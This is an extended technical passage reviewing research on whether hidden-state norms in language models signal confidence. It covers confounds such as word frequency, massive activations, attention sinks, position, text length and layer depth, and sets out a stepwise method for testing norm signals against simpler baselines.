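D is the number of entries and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states at that layer. Both are fixed for a layer, so ranking tokens by G is the same as ranking them by d, the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a state is from the average state, relative to how much states normally vary in each direction. Suppose the average state is (10, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The state (12, 0) is 2 units from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1. The state (10, 1) is 1 unit away and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.

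Li and colleagues compared each token's surprisal with the logarithm of its frequency on 5,000 other sentences. The two were highly correlated in the lower layers, where common tokens had states near the centre and rare tokens had states far from it. The correlation weakened in the upper layers. By the last layer, it was small in BERT and RoBERTa and had disappeared in XLNet. Li and colleagues suggest that the fitted distribution mostly describes common tokens, but they couldn't explain why the effect fades.

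If norms in current language models behave similarly, frequency would distort a norm from an early layer more than one from the last quarter of the layers, where Zhang and colleagues computed their entropy correlations. But a Mahalanobis distance isn't a norm, and BERT is a different type of model. BERT learns to predict a hidden word at that word's own position, so the token at a position and the token predicted there usually have the same frequency. A chatbot's model predicts the next token, so the two frequencies belong to different tokens. In deeper layers, the norm could depend less on the frequency of the token just read and more on the frequency of the next token.

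### Correcting the bias in word vectors

Oyama and colleagues' theorem links a word vector's squared norm to the KL divergence between the distribution of the word's neighbours and that of the whole corpus. They had to account for word frequency when testing it, because a finite corpus exaggerates this divergence for rare words. Suppose a word occurs only once, and we count the ten words on each side of it. Each neighbour then has an observed share of 1/20. A neighbour that makes up one in 10,000 words of the corpus adds (1/20) · ln 500, or about 0.31, to the divergence, even if it appeared there by chance.

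To measure this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus. Shuffling keeps each word's count the same but destroys any real link between neighbouring words. The true divergence is then zero for every word, so whatever remains is sampling error. They averaged the result over ten shuffles and subtracted it:

ΔKL(w) = KL(w) − average KL(w) over the shuffled corpora

Retraining the word vectors on every shuffled corpus would have taken too much computation, so they corrected the norm differently. They grouped words of similar frequency, with at least 50 words in each group, and subtracted the 3rd percentile of the group's squared norms from the squared norm of each word in it. For example, if the 3rd percentile is 9 for words that occur about 20 times, a word in that group with a squared norm of 15 has a corrected value of 6.

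They tested the correction on pairs of a general word and a more specific one, such as "cat" and "munchkin" (a breed of cat). The specific word should be more informative and so have the longer vector. These are the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over four datasets:

| Measure | Specific word is rarer | Specific word is more common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
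| Squared norm | 94.1 | 24.9 | 59.5 |
| Corrected squared norm | 75.9 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| KL divergence | 96.5 | 17.8 | 57.2 |
| Corrected KL divergence | 65.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |

The uncorrected norm mostly picked the rarer word, whether or not it was the more specific one. The correction revealed information in the norm that frequency had obscured. It lowered accuracy on the easy pairs but raised it much more on the hard ones. The squared norm's AUROC for distinguishing proper nouns from verbs also rose from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.52 for word count alone.

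Shuffling removes only the sampling error, while the percentile method removes anything that the words in a frequency group have in common. Oyama and colleagues note that rare words are more informative, so the percentile method may also remove some real signal.

Unlike a word vector, the hidden state for a given word varies between sentences. A similar correction for hidden states could group them by the frequency of the token just read. It would preserve the differences between one occurrence of "if" and another, the ones that could carry information beyond the word itself.

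### Reasoning words or common words?

Zhang and colleagues identify the tokens with the largest norms when Qwen3-8B reasons. At layer 20, they include "can", "may", "might" and "still", and at layer 30 they include "if", "then", "so", "but", "and", "or" and "not". The researchers interpret the layer-30 words as markers that structure a multi-step argument, but these words are also among the most common in English.

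The lists come from word clouds of frequent tokens, in which a word's size depends on its "aggregated" norm. It's unclear from the description whether this is a sum or an average. Suppose "but" occurs 200 times with an average norm of 210, and "irrational" occurs five times with an average norm of 250. "Irrational" would be larger in a cloud based on averages, but "but" would be larger in one based on totals (42,000 versus 1,250). A word cloud based on totals would look much like a list of the most common words.

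Frequency probably can't explain everything in the word clouds, because the prominent words change between the two layers. If both clouds show the same responses, each word occurs equally often in both. In the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters, maths symbols and formatting fragments dominate at layer 75, and connectives become prominent only in the last few layers. Zhang and colleagues also mark the tokens with unusually large norms in five sample responses from Qwen3-8B. These include "if" and "therefore", but also much less common words such as "program", "logic" and "array". They argue that the model doesn't simply amplify a fixed list of words. Five samples are too few to establish this, especially without evidence that the same words have ordinary norms elsewhere.

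A better test would compare equally common words, or different uses of one word. If a larger norm indicates reasoning, the state at an "if" that introduces a case in a proof should have a larger norm than the state at an "if" in small talk, or at "the" and "is" in the same proof. Zhang and colleagues compare layers, reasoned responses with direct ones, and the effect of shrinking the largest-norm states with that of shrinking random ones, but they don't match words by frequency in any of these comparisons.

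Connectives such as "but" and "so" could also have hidden states with large norms because almost any clause can follow them. Next-token entropy should therefore be high there even in text that involves no difficult reasoning. This would fit the positive correlation between norm and entropy, but the norm would then indicate next-token uncertainty rather than reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that long states arise because training corrects the model most at tokens that are hard to predict, and they name rarity as one reason a token is hard to predict. Their explanation concerns the token being predicted, so we would expect long states just before rare words. The word clouds instead show common words, and it isn't clear whether each word is the one the model had just read or the one it generated next. If it is the word just read, the clouds don't test the explanation.

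### Longer output vectors for some languages

The unembedding contains one output vector for each token, and the length of this vector affects how easily the model predicts the token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, a different team from the one behind *The Tell-Tale Norm*, write the logit of a token with output vector e as:

logit = ‖h‖ · ‖e‖ · cos(h, e)

Suppose the final hidden state after rescaling, h, has length 5. If token A has an output vector of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with h, its logit is 5. If token B has an output vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with h, its logit is 4.5. The model ranks A above B even though h is much closer in direction to B's output vector. Dividing each logit by the length of the token's output vector gives 2.5 for A and 4.5 for B, which reverses the order.

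The team wanted to explain why models sometimes switch languages by mistake, for example by putting Chinese characters into a Hebrew sentence. For each group of languages, they calculated the percentage of tokens whose output vectors were among the longest 5 per cent in the whole vocabulary. If length had nothing to do with language, every figure would be about 5:

| Language group | GPT-OSS | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B |
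|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-resourced languages | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Latin script | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 10.7 |

Less-resourced languages had few long vectors in all five models. Chinese and Japanese had many in the Qwen models but almost none in Gemma3 and GPT-OSS, so widely used languages don't always have many long vectors. This is only indirect evidence about frequency, because *Language Confusion Gate* compares groups of languages and doesn't count how often each token occurs.

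These output vectors seem to be longer for common tokens, unlike input embeddings, which are longer for rare ones. Tokens from less-resourced languages may have had too little training for their vectors to grow long, much like the rarest words in the larger corpus of Oyama and colleagues. Output vectors are fixed after training, while the hidden-state norm changes with the input. A long output vector can make a model more certain of a common token without any change in the hidden-state norm.

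### Neurons that adjust for frequency

Some neurons in the last layer change the model's certainty by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. Stolfo and colleagues, who call these token frequency neurons, looked for them because a model's best guess when context gives no help is the unigram distribution, in which each token is as likely as it is in text overall.

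"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" (Stolfo et al., 2024) studies Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, so the frequency of each token can be counted. The less certain the model was, as measured by output entropy, the closer its predictions were to the unigram distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

To isolate the effect of frequency on the logits, they took the log of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary:

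v = log p_freq − mean(log p_freq)

With three tokens that make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of text, v is about (0.83, 0.14, −0.96). If all three logits are equal, adding v to them gives exactly the unigram distribution. When the model already has a strong preference, the effect depends on which token it prefers:

| Logits | Change | Probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | None | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 0.53 |
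| (0, 0, 3) | Add v | 0.21, 0.10, 0.69 | 1.18 |
| (3, 0, 0) | None | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.53 |
| (3, 0, 0) | Add v | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.23 |
| (3, 0, 0) | Subtract v | 0.72, 0.07, 0.21 | 1.09 |

Boosting common tokens makes the model less certain when it prefers a rare token, but more certain when it prefers a common one. In the second case, the model has to suppress the common token to move towards the unigram distribution.

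Stolfo and colleagues tested last-layer neurons with the same mean ablation they used for entropy neurons, but in the second run they held fixed the logits' component along the token-frequency direction v instead of the LayerNorm denominator. If a neuron works through token frequency, its effect should shrink in the second run. The effect on the loss was substantially smaller in that run for the five neurons they selected. Some token frequency neurons changed the output's distance from the unigram distribution as much as some entropy neurons did. They also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

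One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, behaves as described in the last row of the table. When it is more active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, but the output moves closer to the unigram distribution and becomes less certain. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends on average to predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly, as entropy neurons do.

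Entropy neurons act through the length of the final state, but token frequency neurons change the logits directly, so most of their effect depends on the direction in which they move the state. The norm could therefore miss uncertainty that a model expresses through token frequency.

### What an adjustment can remove

When a model is unsure, it shifts towards the unigram distribution, so the frequency of the token it predicts is partly a result of its uncertainty. Controlling for frequency to test whether the norm measures anything else may therefore remove some of the confidence signal too.

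Suppose the norm tracked certainty perfectly, and the model predicted rare words such as "Honolulu" when it was sure and common words such as "the" when it was not. Certainty would then hardly vary among positions where the predicted tokens were equally common. If we compared only those positions, the correlation between norm and certainty could almost vanish, and we might wrongly conclude that the norm tracked only frequency.

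Differences between frequency groups can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided the Pythia vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training text. They gave five Pythia models sequences of tokens to copy, most of which used tokens from only one band. An algorithm searched for a small set of internal connections, called a circuit, that could do the copying. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections found for only one band also worked for the others, and in models above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Common and rare tokens could similarly have different norms even if the model processes them in the same way.

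Controlling for the frequency of the token just read is safer, because that token is already fixed when the model computes the hidden state. This removes differences in certainty that come from the word itself, such as those between "the" and "Hono", and tests whether the norm adds any information beyond them. But in text the model generates, the token just read is also its previous prediction. A model that is unsure for several tokens in a row may keep choosing common words, so controlling for the last word could still remove some of the uncertainty signal. Text written by people avoids this problem because the model didn't choose the words.

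## How much of the signal is position, length or depth?

Position can change a norm far more than word frequency does. In most current language models, the first token of a text has a middle-layer hidden-state norm tens or hundreds of times larger than those of later tokens, almost regardless of which token it is. Norms also grow from layer to layer, and any summary of the norms in a text depends on how many tokens it covers. A measurement that ignores these effects can look like a confidence signal when it mostly reflects the token's position or the layer.

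### Massive activations

A few enormous entries account for nearly all of the first token's extra length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry of a hidden state a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In one layer of LLaMA2-13B, the two largest entries were 1,264 and 781, while the median was 0.4. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest was 7,100. The massive activations always occupy the same few entries of the vector, and they occur only at certain tokens:

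| Models | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 | The first token |
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | The first token and the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | The first token, delimiters such as full stops and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" |

The values of the massive activations barely change with the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text at 4.88, while setting them to zero raised it to 5,729. The model depends on these activations, but they hold almost no information about the particular text. Because they produce the longest vectors in a text, the lengths of those vectors are the least likely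 to reflect the model's confidence.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the entries appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes them into the residual stream. They stay there until layer 31, the second-to-last layer, because each sublayer only adds to the stream, and the sublayers in between change the entries by amounts hundreds of times smaller. The MLP in layer 31 then cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

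The first token develops massive activations because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own state, and this function pushes almost any token towards a direction that the early MLP amplifies strongly. In all seven models the researchers tested, over 98 per cent of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, but the same items rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they are in a similar situation.

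How much the first token's large norm matters depends on the layer where the norm is measured. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tracked the first token's norm through six models on 7,500 school maths problems. The norm jumped at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M regardless of the problem, and stayed high through the middle layers. In roughly the last 15 per cent of layers, the norms of all the tokens became more similar. Measuring the norm at the final layer therefore largely avoids this confound, but using the last quarter of the layers does not. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations are still present in six of the last eight layers.

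### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are often also attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention while contributing little content. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still distribute that weight over some tokens. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe such a head as effectively skipping its contribution, since the vector it reads from the first token is close to zero.

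Massive activations make it easy for attention heads to distinguish sink tokens from other tokens. When the model rescales a state with a few huge entries, the other entries become tiny, so different sink tokens end up with nearly the same vector. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in LLaMA3 8B, that token's norm stayed within twice that of the other tokens, instead of reaching a hundred times or more, and the attention sinks disappeared.

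Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest why training would make the entries so large. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their training signals flow back to it, and its gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The rescaling step divides this gradient by roughly the length of the state, so a longer state limits the gradient. When the researchers weakened these gradients in another way, the sinks remained but the massive activations shrank. In this account, the first token's norm helps to stabilise training and is unrelated to certainty about the next word.

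### The training recipe sets the size

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model and recorded the largest activation in each. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which the first token draws much of the attention:

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
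| Each sublayer's output also rescaled | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The largest activation varies by a factor of about 190 between models that predict text almost equally well, so its size is a poor guide to a model's quality. Rescaling each sublayer's output cut this activation sharply but left the attention sink ratio nearly unchanged, which shows that the two can vary separately.

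Gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current hidden state. A head can then output almost nothing without sending its attention to the first token. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model on sixteen passages of 512 tokens. The largest activation was 17,536 without gating and 378 with it. The largest hidden-state norm, averaged over layers and passages, fell from 11,855 to 146. In a pair of Pythia-410M models that they trained, the largest activation in the peak layer fell from 643 to 157 with gating, and the gated model had slightly lower perplexity. Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gating, so a norm threshold tuned on an older Qwen model could fail completely on a newer one.

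The enormous entries also affect the probes that researchers compare with norms. Probes that predicted the next token from raw middle-layer states did much worse in the ungated Qwen model than in the gated one. The gap mostly closed when Kim and colleagues put every entry on the same scale and trained the probes for longer. So a probe can do badly because the raw states are hard to train on, even though they contain the information.

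Norms also change during training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, continued training a 51-million-parameter model from a point near its peak activation size. With weight decay, the median entry at the sink token fell by 11 per cent even at a constant learning rate; without weight decay, it kept rising. A change in norm between two checkpoints could therefore come from weight decay rather than from anything the model learned about its inputs. In Pythia-410M, three training runs that differed only in random seed had no overlap in their three largest sink entries, so researchers have to locate these entries again for each model.

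### What one token does to an average

The magnitudes for LLaMA2-13B show how badly the first token can distort an average. Its two massive entries alone give it a norm of √(1,264² + 781²), or about 1,486. For an ordinary token, the median entry of 0.4 gives a rough estimate. If the 5,120 entries follow a normal distribution around zero, their standard deviation is about 0.59 and the norm is about 42. These are the averages for texts in which every token after the first has exactly that norm:

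| Tokens in the text | Average without the first token | Average with it | First token's share of the total squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 186 | 99% |
| 100 | 42 | 56 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 43 | 56% |

Prompt length affects the average norm most when prompts are short. Adding one ordinary token to the ten-token prompt lowers its average from 186 to 173, or 7 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent gap Cheang and colleagues found between names the model knew and names it didn't. If the easy questions in a test set were short and the hard ones long, the easy ones would have much larger average norms, and the norm would seem to measure confidence.

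Squaring the norms makes the problem worse, as the last column shows. Some methods treat all the hidden states of a text as one matrix and look for its main directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that when one token's norm is much larger than the rest, that token almost entirely determines the matrix's strongest direction.

The first token can also create a correlation between norm and uncertainty, because its norm can be very large and the model has little context to predict from. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,486 and a next-token entropy of 9 bits. At the other tokens, the norm is about 42 and the entropy averages 3 bits, with a standard deviation of 2 and no relation to the norm. The Pearson correlation is then about 0.69 over ten tokens and 0.29 over a hundred. A rank correlation is much less sensitive to the first token because it uses only the order of the values.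 Zhang and colleagues used rank correlations on the models' responses, which start after the prompt, so the first token probably doesn't explain their result.

The first token also explains most of the very large norm variation that Aparin and Gaintseva found across whole prompts. In the Llama and Qwen models, the variation at individual positions became stable after a few tokens. When they pooled positions from the start of the text, the early tokens inflated the variation, but less so as they included more text.

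Position is much less of a confound for generated tokens. At a given layer, their average norm was nearly constant across positions in most of the instruction-tuned models. It varied more in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because a base model sometimes ends one document and starts another, which would put a special token in the middle of the output. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test this explanation.

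### Special tokens, templates and names

The input to many models is supposed to start with a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker placed before the text. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) showed that this marker can move the massive activations in Mistral-7B. Without the marker, they appeared at the first full stop, not at the first word. With the marker at the start, they appeared at the marker and no longer at the full stop. Inserting the marker after the first full stop instead produced them at both tokens. In Llama-2 models, they appeared at the first position with or without the marker.

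Two laboratories could therefore get very different norms for the same word in the same sentence from the same model, just because only one lab's software adds the marker. A chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message in an instruction-tuned model, can have a similar effect. It puts the same tokens at the start of every prompt, so the user's first word is no longer in the first position. It may also add end markers that act as sinks. Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia-410M model with end-of-text tokens between documents, then inserted one at various points in test passages. Wherever they put it, the inserted token was the strongest sink in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. They measured attention, and the effect on norms could be smaller.

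Position especially affects the norms of names, because natural prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in" often start with one. The name's first token is then in a position where almost any token gets massive activations. With the LLaMA2-13B figures, the norm averaged over a name's tokens is 764 for a two-token name at the start of a prompt and 331 for a five-token name. The shorter name would look far more familiar, and name length was itself a weak predictor of fame in Brzezinka's Bielik study. Reading only the name's last token avoids this problem unless the name is a single token.

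Cheang and colleagues' prompts put the name after words such as "The name of the father of", so the first position can't explain their gap. Punctuation inside a name could still matter. In Mistral-7B without the beginning marker, "Samuel L. Jackson" might contain the first full stop in the prompt and so carry the massive activations. Averaging over thousands of names doesn't remove this problem, because a few states with norms dozens of times larger than the rest can outweigh a 5 per cent difference.

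### Longer texts

Text length affects the sum, average and maximum of norms differently. A sum, such as the score that Zhang and colleagues used for choosing answers, grows with every token. An average that includes the first token falls as the text gets longer. The maximum can rise because, in models such as Mistral-7B, delimiters can have massive activations, and a longer text has more delimiters.

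Dropping the first token may not be enough for long texts. Kim and colleagues trained an ungated Pythia-410M model on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. When they lengthened the test passages from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the first token's average share of attention fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. The average for the strongest sinks stayed at 5.8 per cent, so more of the sink attention went to later tokens. In a separate test on two model families, 43 to 45 per cent of the sinks after the first position were delimiters such as full stops, commas and newlines.

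### Growth with depth

Ordinary tokens also get longer vectors as they pass through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, for example, their norms grow by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes them nearly five times as long. Part of the explanation is geometric. When a sublayer adds an update u to a state h, the new squared length is:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

Adding an update u to the state h gives a squared length of ‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖². If the update is perpendicular to the state, h·u is zero and the state gets longer. The state gets shorter only if 2h·u is negative enough to outweigh ‖u‖². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that updates are unlikely to shorten the state consistently in a space with thousands of dimensions.

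If every layer added a perpendicular update of length 1, the state's length would grow slowly, as √L after L layers, reaching about 5.7 after 32 layers, and each layer would add less than the one before. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that updates would grow with the state because a late layer's update has to be about as long as the state to overwrite what it already holds. Weight decay discourages large weights, so the paper suggests that the larger updates come from γ, the learned scaling factor in each rescaling step. For the state to grow steadily by 4.5 per cent per layer, perpendicular updates would have to be about 30 per cent as long as the state.

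This growth undermines correlations across layers, such as the one Zhang and colleagues found between norms and reasoning features. A stricter test compares the increases from one layer to the next. Suppose the norm over five layers is 10, 12, 13, 17 and 18, and another quantity is 1, 4, 9, 10 and 15. Their rank correlation is 1 because both rise at every layer. But the norm's increases are 2, 1, 4 and 1, while the other quantity's are 3, 5, 1 and 5. The rank correlation between the increases is −1, because the other quantity grows less wherever the norm grows more.

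Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated layer-to-layer changes of this kind in the first token's norm and in a measure of how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions. The correlation averaged −0.9 across models, so the states became less evenly spread at the layers where the first token's norm jumped. In LLaMA3 8B, however, the norm was already large in almost every layer, which left too little change to correlate. Comparing inputs at the same layer, as Cheang and colleagues did with their ratios, avoids the depth problem.

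Some newer designs limit the growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the running sum by the square root of the number of sublayers that have contributed to it. If the updates are independent and equally large, an ordinary 32-layer model with 64 sublayers would end with a state eight times as long as one update, while this design would keep the length constant. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several alternatives, including shrinking each layer's input by a depth-dependent factor and rescaling each layer's output. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* reports that standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of models designed to avoid the growth. A sharp rise in norm in the last layers might therefore be normal in one model and unusual in another.

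## How can one test whether a norm signal reflects confidence?

To show that a norm signal reflects confidence, a researcher has to rule out word frequency, position, text length and layer depth as explanations. The test has eight steps: state the claim, fix where to read the norm, deal with extreme activations, standardise the norms, match the inputs, compare the norm with simpler signals, repeat the test on other data, and change the norm to see whether the model's confidence changes. The order matters because a researcher who picks a layer, a sign or a cut-off after seeing the results can find an apparent signal in noise.

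### State the claim and fix the measurement

The claim should specify one meaning of confidence and the direction of the correlation, such as "final hidden states with larger norms go with higher output entropy". "The norm tracks confidence" is too vague, because a correlation of either sign would seem to support it.

Accepting either sign also inflates the AUROC of an uninformative score. If norms are unrelated to the labels and each of the two groups has 42 names, the AUROC averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Counting 0.44 as 0.56, as Brzezinka did, raises that average to about 0.55. Searching many layers for the best score raises it further, which is why the Bielik study needed its permutation floor. A researcher can avoid both problems by fixing the sign, layer and token in advance, or by choosing them on one half of the data and testing on the other.

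Researchers should not choose which token to measure by which one gives the best score. Brzezinka's measures separated the groups slightly better at the last token of the name than at the last token of the prompt, but the main results use the prompt's last token. An unusual name can produce unusual activity at its own tokens whether or not the model knows the person.

The software can also return the wrong vector. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, point out that common implementations return the last hidden state after the final normalisation. In an earlier version of their work, they normalised it again, which distorted their results. To check the captured state, they rebuilt the model's logits from it. The top token matched the model's own in 96 to 100 per cent of test cases with the corrected state, compared with 16 to 88 per cent with the doubly normalised state.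 This check is even more important in studies of norms, which need the state from before the final normalisation.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports norms from just before the final RMSNorm in Qwen3-1.7B. They averaged 1,665 for questions the model then answered correctly and 1,627 for those it got wrong, with standard deviations of 312 and 184. If both groups were normally distributed, the AUROC for separating them by norm would be about 0.54. There is therefore little difference for frequency or confidence to explain, at least in this model and at this token.

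### Make the norms comparable

One should deal with massive activations before any averaging, most simply by excluding the first token and any delimiters that carry them. If those tokens matter, one can instead compute the norm without the few extreme entries.

Capping the largest entries is another option, but a percentile cap can change more than the outliers. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a cap at the 99th percentile affects about 41 of them, while massive activations occupy only a few. Brzezinka's scores at individual layers changed considerably with the cap, so researchers should fix the cap in advance and also report results without it.

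The next step is to compare each norm with others from the same layer and a similar position:

z = (norm − average norm there) / standard deviation there

A norm of 22 at a layer where the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 2 gives a z-score of 1. A norm of 57 at a later layer with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 6 gives a z-score of −0.5. The second vector is much longer but below average for its layer. The averages and standard deviations should come from separate text, so that the test questions don't affect the scale used to measure them.

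Position is harder to control for in generated text because only long responses reach the 2,000th token, and those tend to come from harder questions. Standardising norms by position therefore doesn't remove the need to compare responses of similar length.

### Match the inputs

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, half about common entities and half about rare ones. The model answers 80 per cent of the common questions correctly and 20 per cent of the rare ones. The norm is high for 80 per cent of the common questions and 20 per cent of the rare ones. Within each half, the norm has nothing to do with whether the answer is right:

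| Entity | Answer | High norm | Low norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Correct | 320 | 80 |
| Common | Wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Rare | Correct | 20 | 80 |
| Rare | Wrong | 80 | 320 |

If we pool the questions, 340 of the 500 correct answers and 160 of the 500 wrong ones have a high norm. When a random correct answer is paired with a random wrong one, the correct answer has the higher norm in 46 per cent of pairs and ties in 44 per cent. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.68. Within the common questions the AUROC is 0.50, because 80 per cent of both correct and wrong answers have a high norm. It is also 0.50 within the rare questions.

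The pooled score comes from comparing answers across the two halves. In 64 per cent of all pairs, the correct answer is about a common entity and the wrong one is about a rare entity, so a signal that recognises common entities usually ranks these pairs correctly. The label "common" or "rare" alone would do better than the norm, with an AUROC of 0.80.

Adjusting the norms and pooling them again isn't always enough. If we code high norms as 1 and low norms as 0 and subtract each half's average, the pooled AUROC is still 0.58, because the norms in the two halves are distributed differently around their averages. It is safer to compute the AUROC within each group and average the results.

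A proper test should compare groups matched on the frequency of the token where the norm is read, entity popularity, name length, prompt length and prompt template. Grammar can matter too, since Vardhan and Teja found that in Pythia-410M, words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree had slightly longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.14.

Comparing different wordings of the same question matches many of these properties at once. Ruscio and Thompson looked for facts that a model recalled with one prompt format and missed with another, so the subject, the answer and their frequencies were identical. If the norm differed consistently between the successful and failed prompts, the difference would have to reflect something other than popularity, although the format could still affect the norm.

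### When matching removes the signal

Matching by popularity can also remove the familiarity that a researcher wants to detect, since models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data (*PhantomBench*, 2026). In the example, the norm separates common entities from rare ones with an AUROC of 0.80, which is a good result if the claim concerns familiarity. Matching by popularity would remove almost all of the difference in familiarity, because each entity would be compared only with others about as common.

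When the goal is to predict correctness, the right control depends on what information will be available when the signal is used. Suppose a product handles the same mix of questions but has no popularity data. Answers with a high norm are correct 68 per cent of the time, and those with a low norm 32 per cent. A system that looked up every low-norm question would catch 340 of the 500 wrong answers and run 160 unnecessary searches. The norm would be useful even though it only reflects popularity. If users asked only about common entities, accuracy would be 80 per cent at either norm, so the norm would be useless.

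Explaining the signal requires testing whether the norm carries information about a particular answer beyond the entity's popularity, so right and wrong answers have to be matched by popularity. Broad popularity groups leave some differences in popularity within them, while very narrow ones may contain only right answers or only wrong ones, leaving nothing to compare. In the least popular group that Cheang and colleagues studied, only 5 per cent of answers were correct.

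### Compare the norm with simpler signals

The baselines should include the number of tokens, output entropy and, where available, popularity. A norm can score well without adding anything to these, so the main comparison is between a predictor that uses only the baselines and one that also uses the norm.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests whether hidden states help predict correctness beyond simpler signals, although it uses trained probes and not norms. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. On school maths problems, answer length and token confidence together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.731, and hidden states alone scored 0.745. Combining them gave 0.797, so the hidden states held some information that the simpler signals lacked.

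That test was flawed because the probe read the reasoning up to the final answer line, and on the study's logic questions 56 per cent of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The probe could therefore have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct instead of predicting whether a later one would be. A new test read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and kept only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The researcher fixed the cut-off rule before generating the data and chose the cut without looking at which answers were right.

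In that test, the probe scored 0.758 and token confidence scored 0.515. Much of the gap could come from question difficulty, because a probe can predict errors by recognising hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline also included features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The improvement from hidden states fell from 0.153 to 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.006 to 0.109, so it might be zero.

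The most informative control compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which held the question's difficulty fixed. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs. A second language model, trained to predict correctness from the visible text alone, did about as well, so the hidden states weren't the only source of information about correctness.

This comparison still did not control for how early each answer appeared. In most pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76 per cent of those pairs but only 52 per cent of the others, so matching the pairs by timing would remove most of the signal. Whether to match them depends on whether early commitment is a confound or part of how the model goes wrong. The same problem arises with response length, which the model determines as it writes and which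 may itself reflect uncertainty.

A norm would need the same treatment, but it is easier to combine with simple features. Earlier versions of the study compressed 24,576 hidden-state features together with a few simple ones, and the simple ones then contributed almost nothing to the combined predictor. A norm is a single number, so a small model can include it alongside length and entropy without this problem.

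The baseline should also include question difficulty, as it does in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, whose benchmark contains well-known facts, obscure facts and facts from after the model's training. Over all questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from the question alone. Among the obscure facts, it did 2.5 points worse. Neither difference exceeds the variation between test folds.

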